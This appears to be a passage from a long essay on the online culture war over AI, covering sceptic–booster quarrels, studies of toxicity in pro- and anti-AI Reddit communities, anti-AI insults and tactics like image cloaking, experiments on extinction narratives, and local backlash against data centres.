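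Second-hand accounts of the quarrel were cruder. Mind Matters (2024), a site that covers artificial intelligence, said Newton insisted that superintelligence was real, dangerous and "coming soon", but he had written that nobody knew whether the current kind of model would lead to superintelligence.

The quarrel continued into 2025. Ed Zitron, who had called Newton's rhetoric "disgraceful" on Bluesky, published the post "The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism", which Bored Reading excerpted. That October, Newton gave WIRED a quote about Zitron that Longreads (2025) called one of the most vitriolic it had seen in a profile.

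### Picking an opponent

Newton was one of the columnists behind what Read called the backlash to the backlash. In January 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that the left was "totally out to lunch" on AI. In March the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein told readers who thought AGI wasn't coming to question that belief.

Read attributed some of the change to better chatbots, and to people with no financial or ideological stake in AI who had found uses for them. He was less impressed by new tools that produce long research reports, because their authoritative style makes mistakes easy to overlook.

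Read also wondered whom the columnists were answering. Even Marcus, Newton's main example, didn't quite fit, Silver seemed to be responding to two tweets, and Klein named nobody. Read concluded that they were really responding to a dismissive mood on social media and had mostly ignored the more rigorous critics.

It is easy to win an argument by answering the other side's silliest remark, and sceptics do this too. The Argument complains that Zitron increasingly fills his articles with interviews in which AI executives look foolish. Their foolishness wouldn't show that AI is a bubble, because that depends on revenue. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) deliberately picks weak remarks, but not all its targets were easy ones. The people it teased for saying that AGI was far off included Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, one of the most respected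 researchers in the field.

The writer may then treat one opponent as the whole camp. This works well because any fault in that person seems to belong to everyone who agrees with them. Marcus accused Newton of doing this to him, and said the blogger Scott Alexander had done the same in 2022. Benjamin Riley answered Newton in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* by sorting the sceptics into at least nine groups, a division that is more accurate than two groups but much harder to remember.

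### Labels as weapons

"Booster" is the sceptics' most successful label for AI's promoters, and in 2025 Zitron tried to define it. He excluded programmers who work with language models every day, naming Simon Willison and Max Woolf, and compared boosters to sports fans who fill their houses with their team's merchandise. His definition makes a booster someone who nags other people about AI out of loyalty.

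Carrigan (2025), in *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’*, expected the word "booster" to spread to anyone who willingly uses a language model. Carrigan thought Zitron's advice on recognising a booster already covered many more people than Zitron's definition did, and that much of it concerned how people had treated Zitron online. Carrigan had left Bluesky partly because of this kind of talk.

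Carrigan's clearest example came from Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology. In *The Booster Shot*, she compared arguing with boosters to arguing with "addicts or cultists" and saw no point in trying. She also called Newton and his podcast co-host Kevin Roose two of the industry's biggest boosters. Newton had written an essay arguing that AI was dangerous, so the label had already become very broad. But Watters didn't apply it to the public. She noted that most people are uneasy about AI, and she wanted to know why its promises appeal to workers at all.

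AI's defenders have their own labels for its critics. The programmer Thomas Ptacek titled an essay "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", though he also said those friends were smarter than him. Belshaw, in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, welcomed Newton's essay and suspected that many critics had never used a language model for much.

"Sceptic" is an unusual label because people want to be called one. In Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Nick Heer argued that a sceptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers, and that Zitron's thinking had become closer to a conspiracy theory. The same post listed stereotypes, buggy code, junk articles, and energy and water use as real problems with generative AI, so Heer wasn't defending the industry. He wanted to reserve a respectable word for people who deserve it, but most readers will probably keep using it for anyone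 who criticises AI.

### When the angry reply becomes evidence

People on both sides also treat hostility as a sign that they are right. Roose wrote of facing a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Zitron, in *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, described a double standard in which sceptics must constantly prove themselves while optimists can speculate freely. According to the notes for Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered*, Zitron thinks the entire culture around AI is a "psyop" meant to silence sceptics. Marcus collected hostile reactions to Newton and quoted a proverb that if three people at a party say you're drunk, you should lie down.

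Roose and Zitron may well be describing their treatment accurately. But people get angry at false accusations as well as true ones, so an angry reply is weak evidence of who is right. Marcus's proverb is a slightly better argument, because agreement among independent observers is some evidence. Most of the people he quoted were fellow critics of AI, though, and several belonged to the group Newton had insulted.

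If each side treats the other's reactions as confirmation of its own view, those reactions can prolong the argument. Newton calls the sceptics' views phony comforts, they reply angrily, and their anger looks to him like the defensiveness he described. His refusal to back down looks to them like proof that he is too close to the industry.

### Why hostile posts spread

Social media may reward this behaviour. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues studied about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "hate", and found that each extra one went with about 20% more retweets. If the effect simply compounds, a tweet with three such words should get

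1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73

times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none. The words helped tweets spread mainly among people with the same politics, so they would be better for rallying a camp than for persuading another.

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news organisations and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the other political side, such as "Democrat" in a post by a Republican, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that someone would share the post. On average, this association was nearly seven times as strong as that for moral-emotional words.

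Later tests of the finding about moral-emotional words have had mixed results. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, found that it predicted retweets no better than a deliberately silly theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. They concluded that enormous collections of tweets can make almost any pattern look meaningful. Brady and Van Bavel then pooled 27 studies and still found an effect, but a smaller one, about 13% per word. The effect is probably real on average but too unreliable to predict how any particular post will do.

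All these results are correlations, and people may use angry words about events that would have spread anyway. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing causation in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for its users with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm showed users more angry posts and more hostility to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose.

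None of this research covered AI, where the sides are newer and looser than political parties. If it carries over, Zitron's "disgraceful" should have been shared more than Marcus's remarks about the need for a treaty, and a post about "boosters" should be shared more than one about benchmark scores. Researchers could check by counting words such as "booster", "doomer" and "sceptic" in posts about AI. The results might differ between platforms because newsletters depend more on loyal readers than on shares, though Birchtree's *AI, self-driving, and evolving your opinions on new tech over time* blames internet discussion in general for pushing people into two-sided views.

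### Critics against critics

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI's opponents comes from other opponents. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published a warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89% of fast-food and counter workers and 47% of truck drivers. The staff got these numbers by giving ChatGPT the government's job descriptions and asking which tasks AI could perform, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025).

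In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, published in the newsletter of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast, Muldowney (2025) attacked the report by Sanders's staff. She objected that the staff had asked a chatbot instead of analysing data, had not interviewed workers who might lose their jobs, and had quoted forecasts from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the consulting firm McKinsey without questioning them. She still supported several of the report's proposals, including a 32-hour week and a tax on robots.

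Pethokoukis (2025), who writes for readers who favour faster economic growth, called the same method a gimmick. A method that both a harm critic and a technology enthusiast reject is probably bad, and this one is, because a chatbot's guess that AI could do a task does not show that someone will lose a job. Employers have to buy the system, customers have to accept it, and most workers do more than one task.

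Profit sceptics complained more broadly that politicians who attacked the AI industry still accepted its story that AI is about to transform the economy. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, called politicians like Sanders "critics, not skeptics" for this reason. Sanders had also met Yudkowsky and warned the Senate about superintelligence. Scherer thought the real danger was a crash. Many data centres depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so even if AI does change the economy, lenders could lose their money if the change is slower than markets expect.

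This argument is strong because it doesn't require AI to be useless. Scherer weakened it by adding that AI is useless for much serious work. He cited a 2025 study in which programmers were 19% slower with AI. The Argument criticised Zitron for using that kind of evidence in 2026, when the tools had become much better.

In July 2026, *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (Marx, 2026) compared Sanders unfavourably with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, although the two politicians had jointly proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. Marx faulted Sanders for a nine-minute video conversation with Anthropic's chatbot and for calling AI probably the most transformational technology in history. He praised Ocasio-Cortez for concentrating on deepfakes, chatbots' effects on mental health and the risk of a financial crash. Marx's own case rested partly on calling chatbots "autocomplete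 on steroids". That description was hard to defend by then, because AI systems were solving mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve.

These critics can all support a moratorium, and Scherer notes that Yudkowsky does too. They would find it harder to agree on what should follow. Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, so that the public shares the wealth. If Scherer is right, that stock could soon be worth far less, and the government would do better to protect pensions from the crash.

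Risk warners have the opposite complaint. Newton argued in his essay that people who believe AI can barely do anything have no reason to prepare for systems that could do great harm. Marx replies that accepting the "myth" of superintelligence leads to regulation that suits the industry. Evidence can help answer whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. But Marcus had already shown that someone can share Newton's concern and still doubt current models, since he thinks they are overrated and wants a treaty anyway.

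### Writers who keep the questions apart

Writers who answer each question about AI separately tend to get replies to views they don't hold. In The Argument, Kelsey Piper wrote that her $100-a-month Claude subscription was worth more than it cost. She also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could both fail, and that demand from programmers alone probably wouldn't justify all the planned data centres. She asked for "better skepticism" rather than less skepticism.

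Zitron says both that AI companies are building far too many data centres and that many of them aren't getting built. Piper pointed out that the second problem would relieve the first, and so offered sceptics the argument that local protesters might be saving the companies from their own overspending.

When Piper said that AI was useful, one reader responded, "Golly, how the goal posts have moved!", and asked what had happened to curing cancer and ending death. Piper hadn't promised either, and the reader was answering the promoters' broader claims. Another commenter agreed with her and complained about the large audience that wants to hear AI is useless, fraudulent and unethical. Two comments can't show how most of her readers reacted.

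Simon Willison, a programmer who uses language models daily, has had a friendlier reception. Zitron did not count him as a booster. Riley listed him among the "technical AI skeptics", who enjoy finding the models' weaknesses, and Willison thought that sounded right. Yet Willison (2025), in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, recommended Ptacek's essay to his readers because its frustrated tone captured how it feels to tell people online that language models are useful.

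## What happens in online communities for and against AI

Many people who argue about AI online gather on Reddit, where users create communities called subreddits and set their own rules. One of these, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in the 15 months after it opened in March 2025. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits to find out how hostile these communities are, whom they attack and what their members do about AI beyond criticising it.

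### How the study measured hostility

Zhang and colleagues began with 74 candidate subreddits and read each one's name, description and 20 random posts. They kept those that existed to support, oppose or debate AI. If the description was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about the conflict over AI. This gave them 15 communities against AI, four in favour and two mixed. For comparison, they added four large general communities, such as r/ChatGPT, where people discuss AI of all kinds.

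The researchers collected every post from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 15 June 2026, rather than searching for terms such as "AI slop" and "luddite", which found only 30% of the posts in a sample from the conflict communities. They then dropped deleted posts and those with fewer than five words of text below the title. About half the posts in the conflict communities had no such text, and many of those were presumably memes and screenshots. The study also left out comments, where most of the discussion on Reddit takes place.

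A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the discussion. Strong criticism of an AI company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three of the researchers independently labelled 766 posts. Their agreement on posts from the conflict communities had a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, then tested how well several language models reproduced the final labels.

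The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels. It found 88 of the 112 posts that the researchers considered toxic and wrongly flagged 32 others. In the conflict communities it missed 22 and wrongly flagged 25, so the errors nearly cancel out in the overall toxicity rate. It was worse at identifying whom a post attacked. It chose a different target from the researchers in 30 of the 88 toxic posts it found, though it confused AI's supporters with its opponents in only five. The figures for targets are therefore less reliable than those for toxicity.

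### Who attacks whom

| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic | Whom the toxic posts attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | 67.2% attack AI's opponents |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | 46.5% attack AI's supporters |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All conflict communities (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | – |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | 67.5% attack AI systems and companies |

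Posts in the conflict communities were nearly seven times as likely to be toxic as posts in the general ones. The gap is still large if every subreddit counts equally (26.3% against 4.4%).

Moderation might explain some of the gap. Users or moderators had deleted about 31% of the posts in the general communities, compared with 8% in the conflict communities, and the deleted posts may have been ruder than the rest. But for the general communities to reach a toxicity rate of 30%, at least 59% of their deleted posts would have to have been toxic, which seems unlikely for forums that also attract a lot of spam and repeated questions. A simpler explanation is that people who join a forum to oppose or defend something arrive ready to argue. Zhang and colleagues call the gap descriptive because they didn't match the two kinds of community on size, topic or moderation.

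Multiplying the rates in the table gives the share of all posts that insulted the other side: about 24% in pro-AI communities and about 14% in anti-AI communities. The data don't support the conclusion that AI's defenders are nastier than its opponents.

One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic. The rate in the other three pro-AI communities together was only 9.8%. The overall figure is almost entirely a measurement of one forum:

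(0.943 × 37.2%) + (0.057 × 9.8%) ≈ 35.6%

Posts in the same forum share its members, moderators and habits, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence about AI's supporters. When each community counts once, the order reverses, with pro-AI communities averaging 25.3% and anti-AI ones 27.5%. A test on this basis gave a *p*-value of 0.70 for the differences between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 70% of the time if a community's stance were unrelated to its toxicity. But with only four pro-AI communities, the study could have missed a real, moderate difference.

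Similarly, the figure of 46.5% for attacks on AI's supporters comes mostly from the three largest anti-AI communities. In r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems. Of the 13 anti-AI communities with enough toxic posts to compare, seven attacked AI's supporters more often than AI systems and companies. Pro-AI communities attacked people more consistently, perhaps because an angry critic can insult a chatbot, a company or a user, while someone who likes all three can only insult the critics.

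### More posts, same temper

The number of analysed posts from the conflict communities grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. Their toxicity rate rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024. Since then, the monthly rate has stayed between 26.7% and 35.2%, even when AI was in the news.

In March 2025, for example, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the conflict communities rose by 141% that month, but the toxicity rate stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

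Even if the share of toxic posts stays the same, their number rises as a forum gets busier. If a forum goes from 1,000 posts a month to 2,410 and 30% are toxic throughout, toxic posts rise from 300 to 723. Members would see more than twice as much hostility and could reasonably feel that the argument had become nastier.

The rate didn't rise, so the additional posts were apparently no ruder than the usual ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test why. Regular members may have posted more often in their usual manner, or newcomers may have adopted the forum's manner. Earlier research found that political subreddits each have their own standards of acceptable rudeness, which would help explain why a busy month doesn't change them.

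### Clankers and AI bros

The conflict has produced many insults. The best known is "clanker", a word for robots and chatbots that Axios' *Clankers* (2025) traces to a 2005 Star Wars video game. In July 2025 a post on X about a clanker answering a customer service call received more than 200,000 likes. The Arizona senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let callers speak to a human, according to the British magazine Prospect. By December the word was in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025).

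*Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, sorts other insults by their targets. "Slop" refers to AI's output, "prompstitute" to some of the people who use AI, "Neo-Luddite" to people who oppose it, "AI bro" to people who promote it, and "cogsucker" usually to people attached to a chatbot.

People disagree about whether "clanker" is a slur. Axios quotes the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who reserved "slur" for terms that disparage people for things such as race, religion or gender. By that definition, an insult to a chatbot wouldn't count. Of the 20 news articles Mütt examined, 13 called the new words slurs without qualification in the headline, then softened the claim in the text. Some Reddit users objected that others were using robot insults as a cover for racist ones. Mütt found examples of this, along with many users who rejected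 them. Mütt deliberately selected discussions in which people argued about the words, so the thesis can't show how common either reaction is.

The linguist Adam Aleksic sees a paradox in insulting machines this way, because a slur-like word treats its target as a being that someone could degrade. "AI bro" doesn't raise this paradox because it describes a person, who can read it and be hurt even though the term is milder.

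### Protecting work and striking back

Zhang and colleagues also looked for practical opposition to AI. They searched all the posts for 46 known tools and tactics, then had GPT-5.4-mini read the 23,913 that matched. It identified 3,312 that proposed, shared, asked about or seriously discussed a concrete action. These made up about 1% of posts in the conflict communities and 0.2% in the general ones. Most of them only discuss an action, so they don't show how many people took one.

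In the conflict communities, 56% of these posts concerned training data or its collection. The most common subject was image cloaking, in which artists use software such as Glaze to alter a picture slightly so that a model can't easily learn their style from it. Members also discussed blocking the programs that gather web pages for AI companies, moving to art sites that exclude AI, and legal complaints. Data poisoning, or deliberately feeding models bad material, made up only 4.6% of the actions across all 25 communities. In the general communities, more than half the posts were about detecting AI-made material, often in connection with schoolwork.

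Cloaking is mostly defensive, since artists apply it to their own pictures. Poisoning is closer to retaliation, because it is meant to make a model worse for everyone who uses it. In anti-AI communities, nearly half of the threads announcing such a tool contained doubts about it.

AI's supporters were more tolerant of the tools than the insults suggest. Of the 63 posts in pro-AI communities about cloaking, poisoning or trapping data-gathering programs, 14 were critical. Six of these questioned whether cloaking works and five mocked the people who use it, but none objected in principle to artists protecting their work.

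The search was very good at finding posts that named a cloaking tool, but it caught only an estimated 9% of posts about opting out of training and 2% of those about miscellaneous actions. These figures therefore probably greatly undercount quieter forms of resistance, such as asking a company not to use one's pictures.

Users who post about an action are less likely to post something toxic than others who post as much and mainly use the same subreddit. Of the 2,464 users who posted about an action, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all users, so their odds of having done so were about three times as high. But people who post more have more chances to do both. After adjusting for how much people post, the odds are only 1.41 times as high, and after also adjusting for which subreddit they mainly use, they are 0.69 times as high. Many of the users who discuss actions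 are just exchanging advice about software.

### Reports, votes and bans

The study found only 25 posts about acting against the other side, 12 in pro-AI communities and 13 in anti-AI ones. People in pro-AI communities suggested reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators and coordinating votes, while those in anti-AI communities described reporting AI-generated pictures as spam and trying to use copyright-detection systems against AI-generated videos. Only five posts on each side proposed or described a concrete step. The others mostly expressed anger or, on the pro-AI side, documented harassment by opponents. The sample is too small to show which side behaves worse.

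Much of this is an attempt to use rules against people instead of answering them. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing with the state of California, says that downvoting a post isn't harassment, but that abusing someone or encouraging others to do so is. It also says that Reddit forbids interfering with or disrupting its communities, which should cover brigading, in which members of one community flood another with comments or votes.

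Moderators can also keep the other side out. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI ones. A ban of this kind punishes people for the company they keep, whatever they have written. It probably spares a community some unpleasant visitors, but it also removes the people most likely to point out its mistakes. (Reddit users have made a similar complaint about Ed Zitron's forum.)

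Communities that aren't about AI have had to choose rules about it too. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some creative subreddits ban AI-generated work, while others allow it with limits, such as one post per user per week. By contrast, the AI art forum r/aiArt forbids members to question whether a picture came from an AI.

On 24 October 2026, r/opensource, a forum for software whose code anyone can use and change, banned AI projects. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the moderators also added rules that shut out developers who work alone or don't speak English. They promised to revisit the rules after a backlash, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026). Ordinary developers can evidently lose a place to show their work because of measures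 aimed at AI.

A ban may still make a community calmer. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) looked at comments suggesting that someone's picture was AI-generated. In art communities with no rule against AI, the share of these comments that were negative rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% by the end of the year. In communities that banned AI art, it rose only from 39% to 42%. Moderators in communities with a ban may have removed suspicious pictures before members got angry, or members of the other communities may have become less tolerant.

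Some communities also expect people to take a side. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes Chinese online communities where people commission drawings from artists. Members expect the artists to oppose AI publicly, but disagree about what counts as using it. Some object even to using it for ideas or pose references. Artists who depend on commissions have a good reason to denounce AI there, whatever they privately think.

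Social pressure makes artists' statements about AI harder to interpret. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. It also describes companies pushing artists to use AI and audiences punishing them if they do. Most of the dislike is surely sincere, since image generators could hurt artists' income, but the near-unanimity may partly reflect what colleagues and customers want to hear.

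### Who spoke first about ChatGPT

Occupation mattered from the beginning. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between its launch and 1 February 2023. A language model classified each tweet as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT, and it matched a researcher's classifications 87% of the time. About 31% of the tweets were positive and 51% were neutral.

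The researchers also used the model to identify the occupations of about 494,000 users from their profiles. They then used O\*NET, an American database of jobs, to look up how much skill in writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires.

People in jobs that need more programming skill joined the discussion earlier, and people in jobs that need more writing skill joined later. Each additional unit of mathematical skill was associated with about 9% higher odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral, and each additional unit of writing skill with about 10% lower odds. These differences are modest and were detectable because the study was so large.

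On 10 December 2022, someone described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many writers, editors and art directors responded with criticism about ethics, artistic integrity and the value of creative work.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues interpret the pattern as economic self-interest, since ChatGPT could help technical workers but might replace writers. That fits the children's book episode but can't fully explain the pattern. ChatGPT could also write code, so programmers had reason to worry too, and Meredith Ringel Morris has since reported slower hiring of junior programmers. Technical workers may also have been more positive because they enjoy new software, and writers more negative because they object to how companies obtained the training data.

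To study culture, the researchers gave each user the score of their country on three scales devised by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Users in more individualist countries joined earlier and were more critical. If two countries are 50 points apart on the scale of individualism, the odds that a tweet is negative rather than neutral are about

e^(0.006 × 50) ≈ 1.35

times as high in the more individualist one. In countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, users were slightly less positive, but they joined no later. Acceptance of unequal power, the third scale, made no detectable difference. The result for individualism is the reverse of what an earlier survey found within the United States, where individualists were keener on AI. Both can be true, because a country's score describes its average and says little about any particular user.

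Like the Reddit study, this one covers a single platform and only people who chose to post. Twitter had many technology workers and academics and few manual workers, and most users' profiles didn't reveal an occupation. The study also ended after two months, before much of the backlash had developed.

People who joined the conversation later were less positive on average. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became less positive mainly because of these newcomers, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Suppose 100 programmers start a discussion and 40 are positive. If 100 writers then join and 20 are positive, the positive share falls from 40% to 30% without anyone changing their opinion.

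This probably did happen on Twitter, but the evidence is incomplete. The analysis compared the average stance of people who joined at different times and found that newcomers were less positive. It didn't track individual users from month to month, so it can't rule out that some early users also became less positive.

Over a longer period, many members of the public did change their minds. Pew chooses whom to survey, so the jump in concern it measured between 2022 and 2023 can't have come from sceptics deciding to speak up.

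## Whether commentary leads the backlash or follows it

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points in Pew's surveys between 2022 and 2023, equivalent to roughly 36 million of the about 260 million adults in the United States. Shifts like this have three competing explanations.

The first is that commentators and campaigners frightened people. Andrew Ng believes something like this, judging by his complaints about groups that test messages to turn the public against AI. The second is that AI companies frightened people themselves, by announcing that their products would eliminate jobs or escape control. The third is that people reacted to a hard job search, a higher power bill or a bad chatbot, and writers took up complaints that already existed. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

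| Cause | When hostility should rise | Who should turn hostile first | What they should object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators and campaigns | After a wave of articles, videos or advertisements | People who follow the critics closely | Whatever the critics emphasise, even if few people can see it for themselves |
| The industry's own claims | After executives' warnings | Workers whose jobs the executives say will go | Job losses and catastrophe |
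| Experience | After layoffs, bills or building plans, and before national coverage | Artists, graduates and neighbours of data centres | Costs to themselves and their towns |

The rise in 2023 could have come from commentary, from AI companies' own warnings or from people's direct experience of AI. Sceptical newsletters were too small to have caused it, since Ed Zitron's had only about 22,000 subscribers at the end of that year. But newspapers and television reach far more people, company leaders signed the statement on extinction risk that May, and many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time.

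### What five headlines can do

Experiments can show whether alarming stories change minds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the "distraction hypothesis", the idea that talk of AI destroying humanity makes people care less about the harm AI already does.

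The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

Three of the four groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

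The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with no headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | *p*-value | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
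| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The corrected values matter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, about

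69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of the tests would be expected to look significant by chance. After correction, only three of the results in the table are clearly significant, and all three are increases in concern. Extinction stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in one study they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harm.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third study. Judging from that study's *p*-value, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

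Hoes and Gilardi measured only what individuals think, not some of the other effects critics fear. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction stories could still affect which research gets funded or what regulators pay attention to.

The experiments show that commentary can change opinions, at least for a few minutes. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. But participants had to look at the headlines, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. In all groups, including the one that saw no headlines, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. People evidently didn't need extinction stories to worry about jobs or misinformation, though by 2024 participants had already had more than a year of news about both.

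Some campaigners have reached a similar conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Extinction warnings drew a weak response, which the researchers attribute partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty connecting the threat to their own lives. Campaigners who switch to messages about jobs or mental health are following public concern at least as much as creating it.

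Pew's February survey also provides some evidence against commentary as the main cause. If people were mainly reacting to commentary, those who had heard a lot about AI should have been more likely to expect harm than those who had heard a little, but they weren't.

### The industry's own warnings

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman begins by arguing that people fear AI will do terrible things because the companies selling it said it would. In 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks executives made such forecasts partly to impress investors and partly to scare businesses into buying AI before their competitors did.

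Krugman gives four other explanations, which he says reinforce one another. Employers and companies such as Google push AI on workers and customers who didn't ask for it. Data centres take up land, electricity and water. Technology companies had already lost the public's trust, and people associate AI with billionaires who have too much power. These four explanations are mostly about what the industry did, whereas his first is about what it said, so his essay supports the third account at least as much as the second.

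In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% said the effect was negative. According to Krugman, that goodwill had gone by 2022. ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of that year, so neither AI newsletters nor warnings about chatbots can have caused much of the decline. Krugman also notes that Americans were enthusiastic about the internet in 1999, which makes it harder to dismiss the reaction to AI as the usual fear of anything new.

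Amodei's forecast came too late to explain the rise in concern in 2023, but it might explain some of the more recent change. Pew found that concern rose most between 2025 and 2026 among adults under 30, the group to whom entry-level jobs matter most. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports a Gallup poll of Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, in which excitement about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year while anger rose from 22% to 31%.

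However, the job market for graduates was also getting worse, and executives were citing AI as a reason for staff cuts. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed. A graduate who can't find work may blame AI because of the rejections, because of what Amodei said, or because an executive in the news said AI had made the job unnecessary.

### Neighbours first, then governors

Disputes over data centres make it easier to see who moved first, because each has a place and a date. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. That June, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania was still saying he was "proud" of a $20 billion investment by Amazon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026).

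| Date | Residents and voters | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Local resistance blocks or delays 20 projects | Shapiro promotes Amazon's data centres |
| March 2026 | 71% tell Gallup they oppose local construction | Many governors still court developers |
| May–June | Campaigners demand pauses and bans | Ohio's governor pauses new tax breaks, but few politicians support a ban |
| July | – | New York imposes a one-year pause |
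| August | Opposition up 12 points since February and March, in a University of Pennsylvania poll | Shapiro and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas have tightened their rules |
| September | – | Abbott orders a halt to permits |
| November | Local votes go against data centres almost everywhere | – |

Politicians clearly followed the backlash. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described political energy as only slowly catching up with voters' anger. Sarah Longwell, a Republican pollster, said voters in her focus groups constantly brought up data centres while Washington overlooked the issue, according to Raw Story's *Pollster reveals fight flying under radar that's enraging swing voters*. Alexander's state representative, who had learned about the anger from residents, told him much the same.

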